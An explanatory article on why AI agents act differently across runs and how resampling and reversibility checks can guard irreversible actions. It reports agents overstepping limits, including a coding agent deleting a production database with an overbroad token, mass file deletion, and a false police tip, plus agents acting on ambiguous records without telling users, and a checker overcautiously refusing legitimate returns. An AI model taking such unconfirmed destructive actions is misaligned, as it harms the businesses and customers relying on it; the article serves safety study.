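# Should an AI agent resample and check itself before irreversible actions?

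## Why the same agent can act differently each time

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to do something, such as run a command, send an email or issue a refund. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and clean up databases, often with nobody watching each step. If the same agent is started twice on the same task from the same point, it may act differently each time, which is called run-to-run variation. Some of its possible actions are irreversible, meaning that their effects can't be undone or are too difficult or expensive to undo.

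### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers try changes before customers see them, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains, but which allowed any action on the account, including deletion. The agent deleted the volume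 that held the live data in nine seconds, with a single request and no confirmation step.

What happened to the backups is less simple than the first headlines suggested. Railway stored its volume backups in the same volume, so they went too, and the newest copy Crane could reach was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. But Railway also kept offsite disaster backups. On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database*, has both companies confirming it. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your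 database. Guardrails fix that*, explains the confusion. A deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect at once, with no undo, although the same deletion in its web dashboard waited 48 hours, and the older route that the agent used also made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. So for about three days PocketOS had good reason to treat as permanent a loss that was not. (It was not the last such accident: Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.)

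When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading this as insight, since a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. Rerunning the agent several times from the credential mismatch, on a dummy system, would have given better evidence of the cause, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions anyone doing so. If nine runs in ten had stopped to ask about the credentials, the deletion was an unlucky sample. If the agent had deleted the volume in all ten, something in its instructions, context or training reliably caused the deletion, and resampling would not have helped.

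### From one token to a different command

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the process with a toy customer-support agent that has received a message about a refund. At each position the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

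$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator picks. A low temperature piles the probability onto the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. With four candidates, each standing for the tool the agent calls next, the toy numbers come out like this:

| Candidate | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
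| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 gives lookup_order, one from 0.637 to 0.839 gives escalate_case, and so on up the column. Although lookup_order is the most likely first move, the chance that ten runs in a row all begin with it is only about 1% (0.637 to the tenth power). About one in six sets of ten runs would contain at least one outright denial. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of ten matching first moves to only about 25%.

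Suppose one run draws lookup_order and another draws escalate_case. The chosen token joins the context, and the model computes every later token with it in view, so the first run goes on to write an order number and the second writes a reason for escalating. An ordinary program parses the finished text as a tool call and executes it. The first run gets back an order record; the second gets back whatever the escalation system returns. Those results enter the context for the next round, and from then on the two runs are working from different material. (Real tool names usually span several tokens, so the split comes at the first fragment that differs. Nothing else changes.)

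An agent can call the same tool in two runs but give it different input. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that ends with `WHERE status = 'active'` in one run and `WHERE status IN ('active', 'pending')` in another. Both are valid and look almost alike, but the second also matches pending rows. If the query only reads data, the extra rows might make a report slightly wrong, but if it deletes data, those rows are deleted too.

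### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably make an agent's runs identical. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, so the software normally takes the highest-scoring token every time instead of drawing one at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of three open-weight models on 500 software-repair tasks. Each model was tested in two scaffolds (the programs that operate the loop around the model), with ten runs per task in each configuration. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B in one scaffold solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across ten runs with identical settings. Across the configurations, results varied at least as much between runs at temperature zero as at each model's recommended temperature, and sometimes more. Pairs of runs often diverged within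 the first few percent of their tokens.

An agent can act differently each time partly because computers round the numbers they store, so the order of an addition can change its result. In the example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. If the order stayed fixed, the same rounding error would recur each time. But a model server handles many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which traced most variation at temperature zero to batch sizes changing with the load on the server. The resulting differences in token scores are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one ranks first, and everything after that token can change too. An agent's choice of command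 may therefore depend on how busy the server is.

Engineers can fix this on machines they control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the serving program SGLang whose results do not depend on the batch, with an average slowdown of about 34%. This version also accepts a seed, a starting value for the pseudo-random numbers, so an operator can replay a run even at a temperature above zero. A company that uses a model through a commercial service usually lacks this control, and the provider may change the hardware or the model.

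Even a perfectly repeatable model can act differently from one run to the next because its inputs can change. Customers sign up between runs, a web page changes, or a request times out. The agent then has a different context and may have good reason to act differently. Hydari and Iqbal therefore want "temperature zero" read narrowly, as usually meaning that the software no longer draws at random on purpose, not that the whole run will repeat.

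If an operator did freeze every source of variation, the agent would write the same command every time, even when the command is wrong. The supposedly repeatable setting, temperature zero, can also make a model perform much worse. In the software-repair experiment, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero in the same scaffold, though temperature made no significant difference for a stronger model, Devstral-2. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching through documents. On average, the models took between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs. The most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the most accurate, but 61% of its errors fell on questions where its ten runs followed at most two sequences, so those errors were about as repeatable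 as the rest of its behavior. Fixed seeds are still useful for testing and for reconstructing an accident from logs.

### Same tool, different arguments

For deletions, it matters a good deal whether runs differ in which tool they call or in what they pass to it. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, separated the two. Yagubyan gave agents ten simulated tools, such as contacts, email, calendars and products, and 19 office tasks, which ranged from finding a colleague's address and sending a one-line message to open-ended requests such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Each tool returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model or its server. Six models (four from OpenAI, plus Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted every task ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs.

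The first measure compares the lists of tool names from two runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, subtracts the result from one, and averages over all pairs of runs. The second measure is the share of argument name-and-value pairs appearing in either run that appear in both, calculated at each step. Tool sequences scored 0.87 on average and arguments 0.69. Arguments varied more when requests were vague, scoring 0.52 on the ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the rest.

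Some of that gap is an artefact of the scoring. When two runs call different tools at a step, they normally score zero on arguments as well, and arguments are compared literally, so "Alice" and "alice" count as a disagreement. Yagubyan also reports that 60% of first differences arose in the first two steps, but the easy tasks averaged about two calls and the hard ones about three, so there were few later steps where a first difference could arise.

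Automatic checks on tools, key arguments and the final reply passed 77.1% of runs. The pass rate was 90.2% where the ten runs mostly agreed on the tool sequence and 61.2% where they agreed less. Agreement on arguments had no significant relation to success (a correlation of 0.12), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That seems right for message wording and for searches, where a rephrased query usually finds the same contact. But none of the ten tools deletes anything. The ones that change stored data or reach the outside world send an email, create a calendar event or create a note. With a deletion, nearly all the danger lies in the arguments, because they determine what gets deleted. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between tools and arguments is still useful.

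### A deletion command that has not yet run

Take an invented case. A company tells its agent to remove the test accounts from its customer database. Staff created these accounts over several years to try out the sign-up form, and nobody labelled them consistently. The agent reads the column names and a handful of rows, in which addresses like test1@example.com appear, and writes:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%';
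```

The percent signs stand for any characters, so the filter matches every address that contains "test". That includes test1@example.com, but it would also match a real customer's address at contest-office.example or greatestates.example. The agent has not checked whether the table contains any such customers.

Another sample from the same point might have produced `LIKE '%@example.com'`, which differs from the first filter starting at the character after the opening percent sign. This filter would spare both of those customers, but it could miss test accounts that staff had registered under other addresses. Yagubyan's measure of tool sequences would show perfect agreement between the two samples because both call the same tools in the same order.

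So far the command is only text. The company can discard it or have the agent write nine more versions, which takes only some computing time, and no customer will notice. Once the database program executes the command, the rows are missing from a system that other people rely on. Erasing the command from the agent's context does not bring them back, just as the PocketOS agent's apology did not restore any bookings. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend validating actions and their arguments before execution, especially when they affect customers, records or money.

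Rerunning the whole task on the live system would be a poor way to find out what else the agent might have done. Mehta notes that runs stop being independent once they share a database that earlier runs have modified. Here, the second run would search a customer table after the first had deleted rows from it, possibly including real customers. Resampling only the next decision, without executing any of the samples, leaves the table unchanged.

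## Recognising an action that cannot be undone

Resampling a decision, or stopping to ask someone about it, takes time, and most of an agent's steps need neither. An agent that cleans up a customer table spends most of its steps reading the data by listing columns, counting rows and looking at samples. If one of those queries is badly written, the agent can run a better one. So the agent, or the software around it, needs a way to pick out the steps that deserve more care.

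The simplest way to recognise an irreversible action is to start by separating actions that only read from those that change something. A mutating action changes the outside world or stored data, whether or not anyone can change it back. Only some mutating actions are irreversible. Correcting the spelling of a customer's name, for example, is hardly irreversible, since anyone who knows the old spelling can type it back in. The two are easy to confuse. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safeguard that asks the user to confirm every mutating action, and in places it calls these actions irreversible.

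### Mutating steps and failed tasks

Cuadron and colleagues wanted to know whether all of an agent's steps matter equally to the outcome. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and changes bookings and orders through tools. For each task they compared the agent's run with a successful reference run. They counted the mutating actions in both runs and took the difference, $d_{\text{mut}}$, then did the same for all other actions, $d_{\text{non}}$. A logistic regression related the two differences to the probability of success $p$:

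$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{mut}}\, d_{\text{mut}} + \beta_{\text{non}}\, d_{\text{non}}$$

Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor that multiplies the odds of success each time the difference grows by one action. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Airline, mutating | Airline, other | Shop, mutating | Shop, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
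| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Each extra mutating difference therefore cut the odds of success by 87 to 96% on airline tasks and by 55 to 92% on shop tasks. (These figures come from the paper's regression table; its introduction appears to swap the two domains.) Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 would succeed at an airline task 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. One mutating difference would lower its success rate to about 14%, while one superfluous lookup would lower it only to about 76%. Yet mutating steps made up 14 to 18% of all steps.

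τ-bench's grading nearly guarantees these ratios, so they are less impressive than they look. It compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one the correct actions would have produced. An unnecessary lookup doesn't change the database, but an unnecessary or missing cancellation almost always leaves it wrong, and the agent fails the task.

The regression also can't locate the original mistake. If an agent misreads the baggage policy at its third step and cancels a booking at its ninth, the mutating difference appears at the ninth. Because the measure only counts actions, refunding the wrong order instead of the right one gives a difference of zero. The regression doesn't account for whether anyone could have reversed the change, either.

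The 14 to 18% figure is probably more useful. Wherever an error began, it can alter something only through a mutating step, and checking every such step would interrupt the agent only about once in six steps. That is still a lot for an agent that works all day, and many of the interruptions would be for changes that are easy to reverse.

### The same action under different circumstances

Whether anyone can reverse a change depends on more than the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

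- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever the agent is acting for can already write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion did not fully meet any of these conditions. Railway had an offsite copy, but Crane needed Railway's staff to restore it, and in the meantime customers had arrived to collect cars. Crane would have had 48 hours to cancel the same deletion if it had been made in Railway's web dashboard. If nobody has tested a backup, even the first condition may not be met.

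Small technical details can also determine whether an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it to see whether the text came back. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari returned an empty box. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting. So whether an agent destroys somebody's draft by closing a tab can depend on the browser and on how the page's developer built the text box.

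Whether an action can be undone also depends on when the agent tries to undo it. If an agent buys the wrong plane ticket, the company may get its money back, but only until the refund window closes. Restoring data can also become harmful as other people keep working. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent's tool created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the other person's row. Restoring a saved copy of a file likewise erased every later edit by a colleague.

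A message fails the condition about outsiders as soon as somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups unintended actions by its model Claude into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one such case. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. The police learned about the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

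Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact, and this one seems to have had almost none, but only because of luck or good spam filtering. If a detective had spent a week on the tip or called the victim's family, deleting the record would not have undone that. The case also shows why reversibility and severity need to be assessed separately. An irreversible action can turn out harmless, while a wrongly cancelled flight can still make someone miss a funeral even if the airline rebooks it a day later. Waghmare and Sufi make the same distinction and do not offer their classes as a substitute for assessing severity.

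### Three ways to sort actions

Waghmare and Sufi turn their conditions into five classes, from R0 to R4. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use four classes in *Revisable by Design* because they want to know how easily an agent can adapt when a user changes the request halfway through. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a program that checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. They sort tools by how another action could reverse their effects. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

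| What anyone can do afterwards | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing needed, since nothing changed | Idempotent | R0, no effect | No label |
| Restore the earlier state exactly | Reversible | R1, restorable | Exact inverse, or reversible under a stated condition |
| Reach an acceptable state at a known cost | Compensable | R2, compensable | Compensable, with a stated loss |
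| Recover only with outside help or open-ended effort | Irreversible, if the cost is prohibitive | R3, hard to recover | No separate class |
| Nothing that helps | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Uses up a resource, or has an external effect |

Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent take R0 actions freely, take R1 actions if it tells the user afterwards, and ask before taking any others. People can also approve a budget for R2 actions in advance. Under this policy, an agent should never take an R4 action without a person's authorisation. The PocketOS deletion looked like R4 for three days but turned out to be R3, since recovery needed another company.

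"Idempotent" is a poor name for actions that change nothing. It normally describes an operation that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, which includes deleting a row. Zhai and colleagues do state separately that the class covers only actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file, and anyone who borrows the scheme should keep that restriction.

A more substantial disagreement concerns email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put any content meant for outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Which is right depends on the email. A correction easily fixes a wrong meeting time, but it doesn't help a patient whose test results went to a stranger. R4 is the safer default for software that has to choose before anyone has read the message, though it leads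 to many unnecessary questions about routine emails, such as those giving meeting times.

### Looking for a way back

POLAR's method is to search for a way back before the agent moves, and that idea is much older than language models. Classical planning programs, as Kang and colleagues recount, treated an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions restored the initial state. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues turned a related idea into a penalty called relative reachability. It compares the state $s_t$ that an agent has brought about with a baseline state $s'_t$, such as the one that would exist had the agent done nothing:

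$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t, s) - R(s_t, s),\, 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all possible states, and $R(x, s)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. The agent is penalised for every state that has become harder to reach. If it pushes a box into a corner from which it can't pull the box out, it loses access to every arrangement with the box elsewhere, so the penalty is large. The penalty for pushing the box along an open floor is small.

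Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, tried to estimate reversibility from experience instead of computing it. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy to return a robot to its starting state. They also trained an estimate of how well the return would go, so that the robot could turn back when the estimate fell too low. Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two observations came first. If the network can order them reliably, as with an intact vase and a broken one, the change between them is probably hard to reverse. These methods need many trials, and some trials break something, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a company's only customer table.

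Kang and colleagues therefore have a person write the knowledge down. For each mutating tool in a domain, this person records which other tool reverses it, on what condition, and with what loss. When the agent proposes a mutating call, POLAR looks through these entries and the current database for a sequence of calls that would lead back. It then scores each step $u$ of the sequence, where $w$ is the weight that the person gave the entry, reflecting confidence in it:

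| Entry for the tool | Score $\phi(u)$ |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | $w$ |
| Reversible while a stated condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it, with a loss | $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| Uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| Has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The whole sequence $\pi$ gets the score of its weakest step:

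$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete return sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Changing a flight counts as compensable because the agent can change it back and pay the price difference. With a weight of 0.9, the change would score 0.81 and pass if the loss were 0.1, but would score 0.72 and fail if the loss were 0.2. Emailing a compensation certificate scores 0. Taking the minimum score across steps makes sense, since nine easily reversed steps don't help if the tenth is a payment that nobody can recall. But POLAR never executes the return sequence or simulates the state after the action, so Kang and colleagues call the sequence a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will work.

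POLAR was tested with six models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which adds a telecom company to the airline and the shop. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell for the two stronger ones. On shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. There, POLAR most often refused calls to return or exchange delivered items, which its entries class as having an external effect. Customers routinely make legitimate requests for both.

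Even the airline gains may not come from the scoring. In one variant, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline has none, so POLAR refused almost every change. Qwen3-8B gained 0.087 in this variant, compared with 0.080 with all the entries in use. Refusing every change can improve results because some airline tasks require the agent to change nothing. In an example from Cuadron and colleagues, a customer who doesn't want to change or cancel a delayed flight is not entitled to a certificate. POLAR's results are therefore not good evidence that its scoring works better than a simple rule against changes. They do suggest that irreversibility alone is a bad reason to refuse. A shop's agent has to process returns, so it is more useful to ask which returns it should check before processing.

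### Fixed labels or the model's own judgement

One way to classify actions is to give each tool a fixed label. This takes little effort and gives predictable results, and an engineer can inspect the labels before the agent runs. Many tools already carry such labels. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only, destructive, or interacting with the outside world.

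Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own classes and compared them with the labels in their registry. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools. The makers' marks would have let 20 tools run without the approval the registry required, including ten marked read-only that the registry rates irreversible. For 41 tools, the marks were stricter than the registry's labels.

The registry may still be wrong. Waghmare drafted it with AI assistance, and when Sufi reviewed 150 of its tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, only 75 of the resulting 148 ratings matched the registry's. Nearly all the others were stricter. Some of the disagreement was over how to treat outsiders who might notice a change, or who would be able to carry out a recovery. Since two colleagues with the same definitions can differ this much, an operator should check someone else's labels before relying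 on them.

General-purpose tools are harder to classify. A browser tool that clicks a button can run a search or send a false tip to the police, and a database tool can count rows or delete them. Waghmare and Sufi therefore add rules based on a tool's arguments, and treat any unrecognised call as irreversible. They also warn against relying only on obvious keywords, because a database command that starts with SELECT normally just reads data but can call a function that changes it.

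A language model can judge a command more flexibly than a list of rules can, because it can read the whole command and the conversation around it. Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with a model-based check in which GPT-4o-mini reviewed each mutating call in two stages. POLAR scored higher with all six models on airline tasks, but the model-based check scored higher in ten of the 12 other combinations of model and task type, sometimes by very little. These results don't show which is better at recognising irreversible actions, because the scores measure completed tasks and the model-based check was adapted from InferAct, a method that reasons about intentions. Kang and colleagues also include a simpler prompt, in which a model sees only the tool's name and arguments and must answer REVERSIBLE or IRREVERSIBLE, but they did not use it for the main results.

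A model answering that simpler prompt would lack most of the facts that determine whether an action can be undone, such as whether a backup exists or a payment has settled. A fixed label has the same gap unless whoever wrote it knew the company's systems. But if the model is the agent itself, it may also judge the action using the same mistaken belief that led to it. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that account is accurate, the same wrong guess would probably have led it to call the deletion harmless or easily reversed. This is a reason to let the model's judgement move an action into a stricter class than its label but never into a more lenient one.

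### Whether agents act differently when an action is permanent

Even a correct label doesn't help if the agent reads it and acts anyway. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents short requests, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations in the system matched that name. Each agent had tools to search, open a record and perform the action, and the description of the last tool included a notice that the action was permanent. An agent that noticed the second reservation should have asked which one the user meant.

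The agents often did not ask. The table compares how often 36 earlier models acted, on average, with the range for three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra).

| Reservations that fit, and what the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One fits; the search returned it | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two fit; the search returned only one, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
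| Two fit; the search returned one and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two fit; the search returned both | 20% | 0% |

Despite the notice about permanence, the earlier models acted in more than half of the runs where the search result showed a count of two reservations. In those runs, the newest models always opened the second record and then never acted. When nothing pointed to a second reservation, they cancelled the one they could see about as often as if it were the only one. More caution before acting could not have helped them distinguish these two cases. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read looks the same in two situations, it will act before asking its first question equally often in both.

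The same thing can happen in customer service. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to τ-bench's shop. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer, earlier models changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models they tried did so in about a fifth.

To test whether permanence matters, Zhao and colleagues repeated some of the ambiguous requests with 13 of the earlier models, but changed the notice to state that the user could undo the action at any time and gave the agent a tool for undoing it. Some models that had held back now acted much more often. When the request named an unambiguous reservation first and the ambiguous one second, four of the 13 acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. When the search tool's description warned that it returned only the first match, three acted 29 to 38 points more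 often.

At least some models respond to whether an action is permanent, and in a sensible direction, but the evidence is thin. The notice and the undo tool changed together, so either could be responsible, and the comparison did not include the newest models. It also covered only cases with two matching records, so it can't show whether the word "permanent" makes a model more careful about doubtful actions or just less willing to act in general.

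An agent can reasonably act first when its action is reversible, provided it mentions its doubt while there is still time to undo the action. Otherwise, a user who doesn't know about the second Sophia Silva has no reason to restore the first one's flight. Twelve of the 13 agents sometimes acted when the search had counted a second reservation, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

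## Drawing the decision again and comparing

When the software around an agent flags a proposed action as irreversible, it can check with fairly little extra compute whether the agent would choose it again. The software holds the command back, gives the model the same context several more times and compares the results. Researchers first used this approach on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, where a wrong answer did no damage.

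### Self-consistency in reasoning problems

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) worked with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model normally produced one line of reasoning per question, at temperature zero. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They called this self-consistency.

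In one of their examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The model has to work out how far he rode between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B computed 60 − 20 and answered 40. Two sampled attempts reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that different lines of sound reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones. Voting among samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on a set of common-sense questions. The model was also more often right on math problems where more of its samples agreed, so low agreement can serve as a warning even without a vote.

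Voting improves accuracy less for newer models than for older ones. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that newer models' accuracy levels off after a few samples and sometimes drops as more are added. These models solve many of the problems on the first attempt, so voting has few errors left to correct.

### The procedure for an action

Wang and colleagues limited self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, so that a program could count the matching ones. A deletion command can take any number of forms. There may also be several good next actions, whereas Henry's trip has one right distance. For a single flagged action, the procedure becomes:

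1. Freeze the state. Save the context from which the agent chose the action, and run no tools in the meantime.
2. Draw $k$ proposals from that context in separate calls, with the temperature above zero, and execute none of them. The agent's original proposal can count as one of the $k$.
3. Group the proposals that amount to the same action.
4. Compute the agreement score $s$, the share of proposals in the largest group. If group $a$ contains $n_a$ proposals, then

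$$s = \frac{\max_a n_a}{k}$$

5. Decide. Under a majority vote, the software executes the most common proposal. Under a unanimity rule, it executes a proposal only if $s = 1$ and otherwise stops or asks. It can also set a threshold somewhere in between and escalate anything below it to a person or a more expensive check.

The sampling can fail without anyone noticing. When Mehta first ran Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7, more than 99% of runs produced identical action sequences. The service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta also changed a second sampling setting, top-p. A company using a unanimity rule with the original settings would have seen almost perfect agreement on both good and bad actions. Before relying on agreement, it should check that the draws can differ, for instance by asking the model to pick a random city ten times.

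### Which proposals count as the same action

Suppose ten draws for the test-accounts deletion produce four different filters. In this invented table, every address at example.com happens to start with "test".

| Filter | Draws | Rows selected |
|---|---|---|
| `email LIKE '%test%'` | 4 | 212 |
| `email LIKE 'test%' OR email LIKE '%test%'` | 2 | the same 212 |
| `email LIKE '%@example.com'` | 3 | 180 |
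| `email LIKE 'test%@example.com'` | 1 | the same 180 |

If the software compares only tool names, all ten draws match and the agreement score is 1.0. If it compares the text of the commands, the largest group has four draws and the score is 0.4. If it compares the rows that each command would delete, the score is 0.6. The row comparison is the most useful here because it ignores differences in wording but still separates commands that would delete different customers.

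The software can find those rows without deleting anything by keeping each filter and replacing `DELETE` with a query that lists the matching customers' ID numbers. Programs that write database queries already use a similar comparison. *DPC* (2026) describes a method that runs every candidate query and groups those with identical results. *ReToolSQL* (2026) does the same with 16 draws and returns a query from the largest group. It also discards any query that finds nothing, which makes sense when somebody wants an answer. For a deletion, finding nothing may be correct, since a colleague may already have removed the test accounts. Draws that find nothing should therefore form their own group.

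Two filters that select the same rows now may select different rows a minute later. If a customer signs up as qa@example.com, `'%@example.com'` selects the new row but `'test%@example.com'` does not. The software can avoid this by deleting the rows with the listed ID numbers instead of running the filter again.

How much detail to compare depends on the tools. *GraphACM* (2026) tests a method that estimates an agent's uncertainty from how consistent its actions are, comparing them either with their arguments or by tool name alone. It reports AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen failure looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Including arguments raised the average only from 0.794 to 0.811. But one model's score rose from 0.807 to 0.907 in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where about half of all steps were "go to"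 commands that differed only in their destination. In AppWorld, where agents called around 200 differently named functions, leaving the arguments out worked slightly better. Database deletions are more like the "go to" commands, since they can differ only in what they delete.

Some superficial differences are easy to remove. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) groups calls by their parsed structure, so a program can ignore spacing and layout. For numbers, the software could allow a tolerance. *VLA-ATTC* (2026) does something like this for robots. It draws two movements, measures the distance between their paths, and acts at once if they are close. A small difference in a gripper's path may not matter, but one wrong digit in an account number can send a payment to a stranger.

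Grouping free text usually requires a model. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, sampled a web agent's next action. A second model call merged entries such as "N/A" and "Not found", with instructions to keep entries apart if unsure. On one set of 341 tasks, eight draws with grouping gave a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 83.3% without it. (The paper's text reports a rise from 80.1%, but its table gives that figure for 32 draws.) With 16 draws the difference was 0.3 points, so grouping helped a little at best.

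Treating two commands as different when the software can't tell whether they are equivalent is also the right default before an irreversible action. Under a unanimity rule, wrongly separating equivalent commands makes the agent stop when it could have acted, while wrongly merging different ones may let it delete rows that half the draws would have left alone.

### Voting or requiring unanimity

In the example, six draws out of ten would delete 212 rows, possibly including real customers, and the other four would delete only the 180 at example.com. Suppose these proportions are the model's true probabilities. With three independent draws, the outcomes would be:

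| Rule | Deletes 212 rows | Deletes 180 rows | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on one draw | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Majority of three | 64.8% | 35.2% | 0% |
| All three must agree | 21.6% | 6.4% | 72.0% |

The majority vote makes the harmful deletion more likely, because voting favors the action the model already picks most often. Requiring unanimity makes it much less likely, but only because the draws often disagree and the agent stops. When all three draws match, they choose the harmful deletion 77% of the time. With ten draws, the chance of a unanimous harmful deletion falls to 0.6%.

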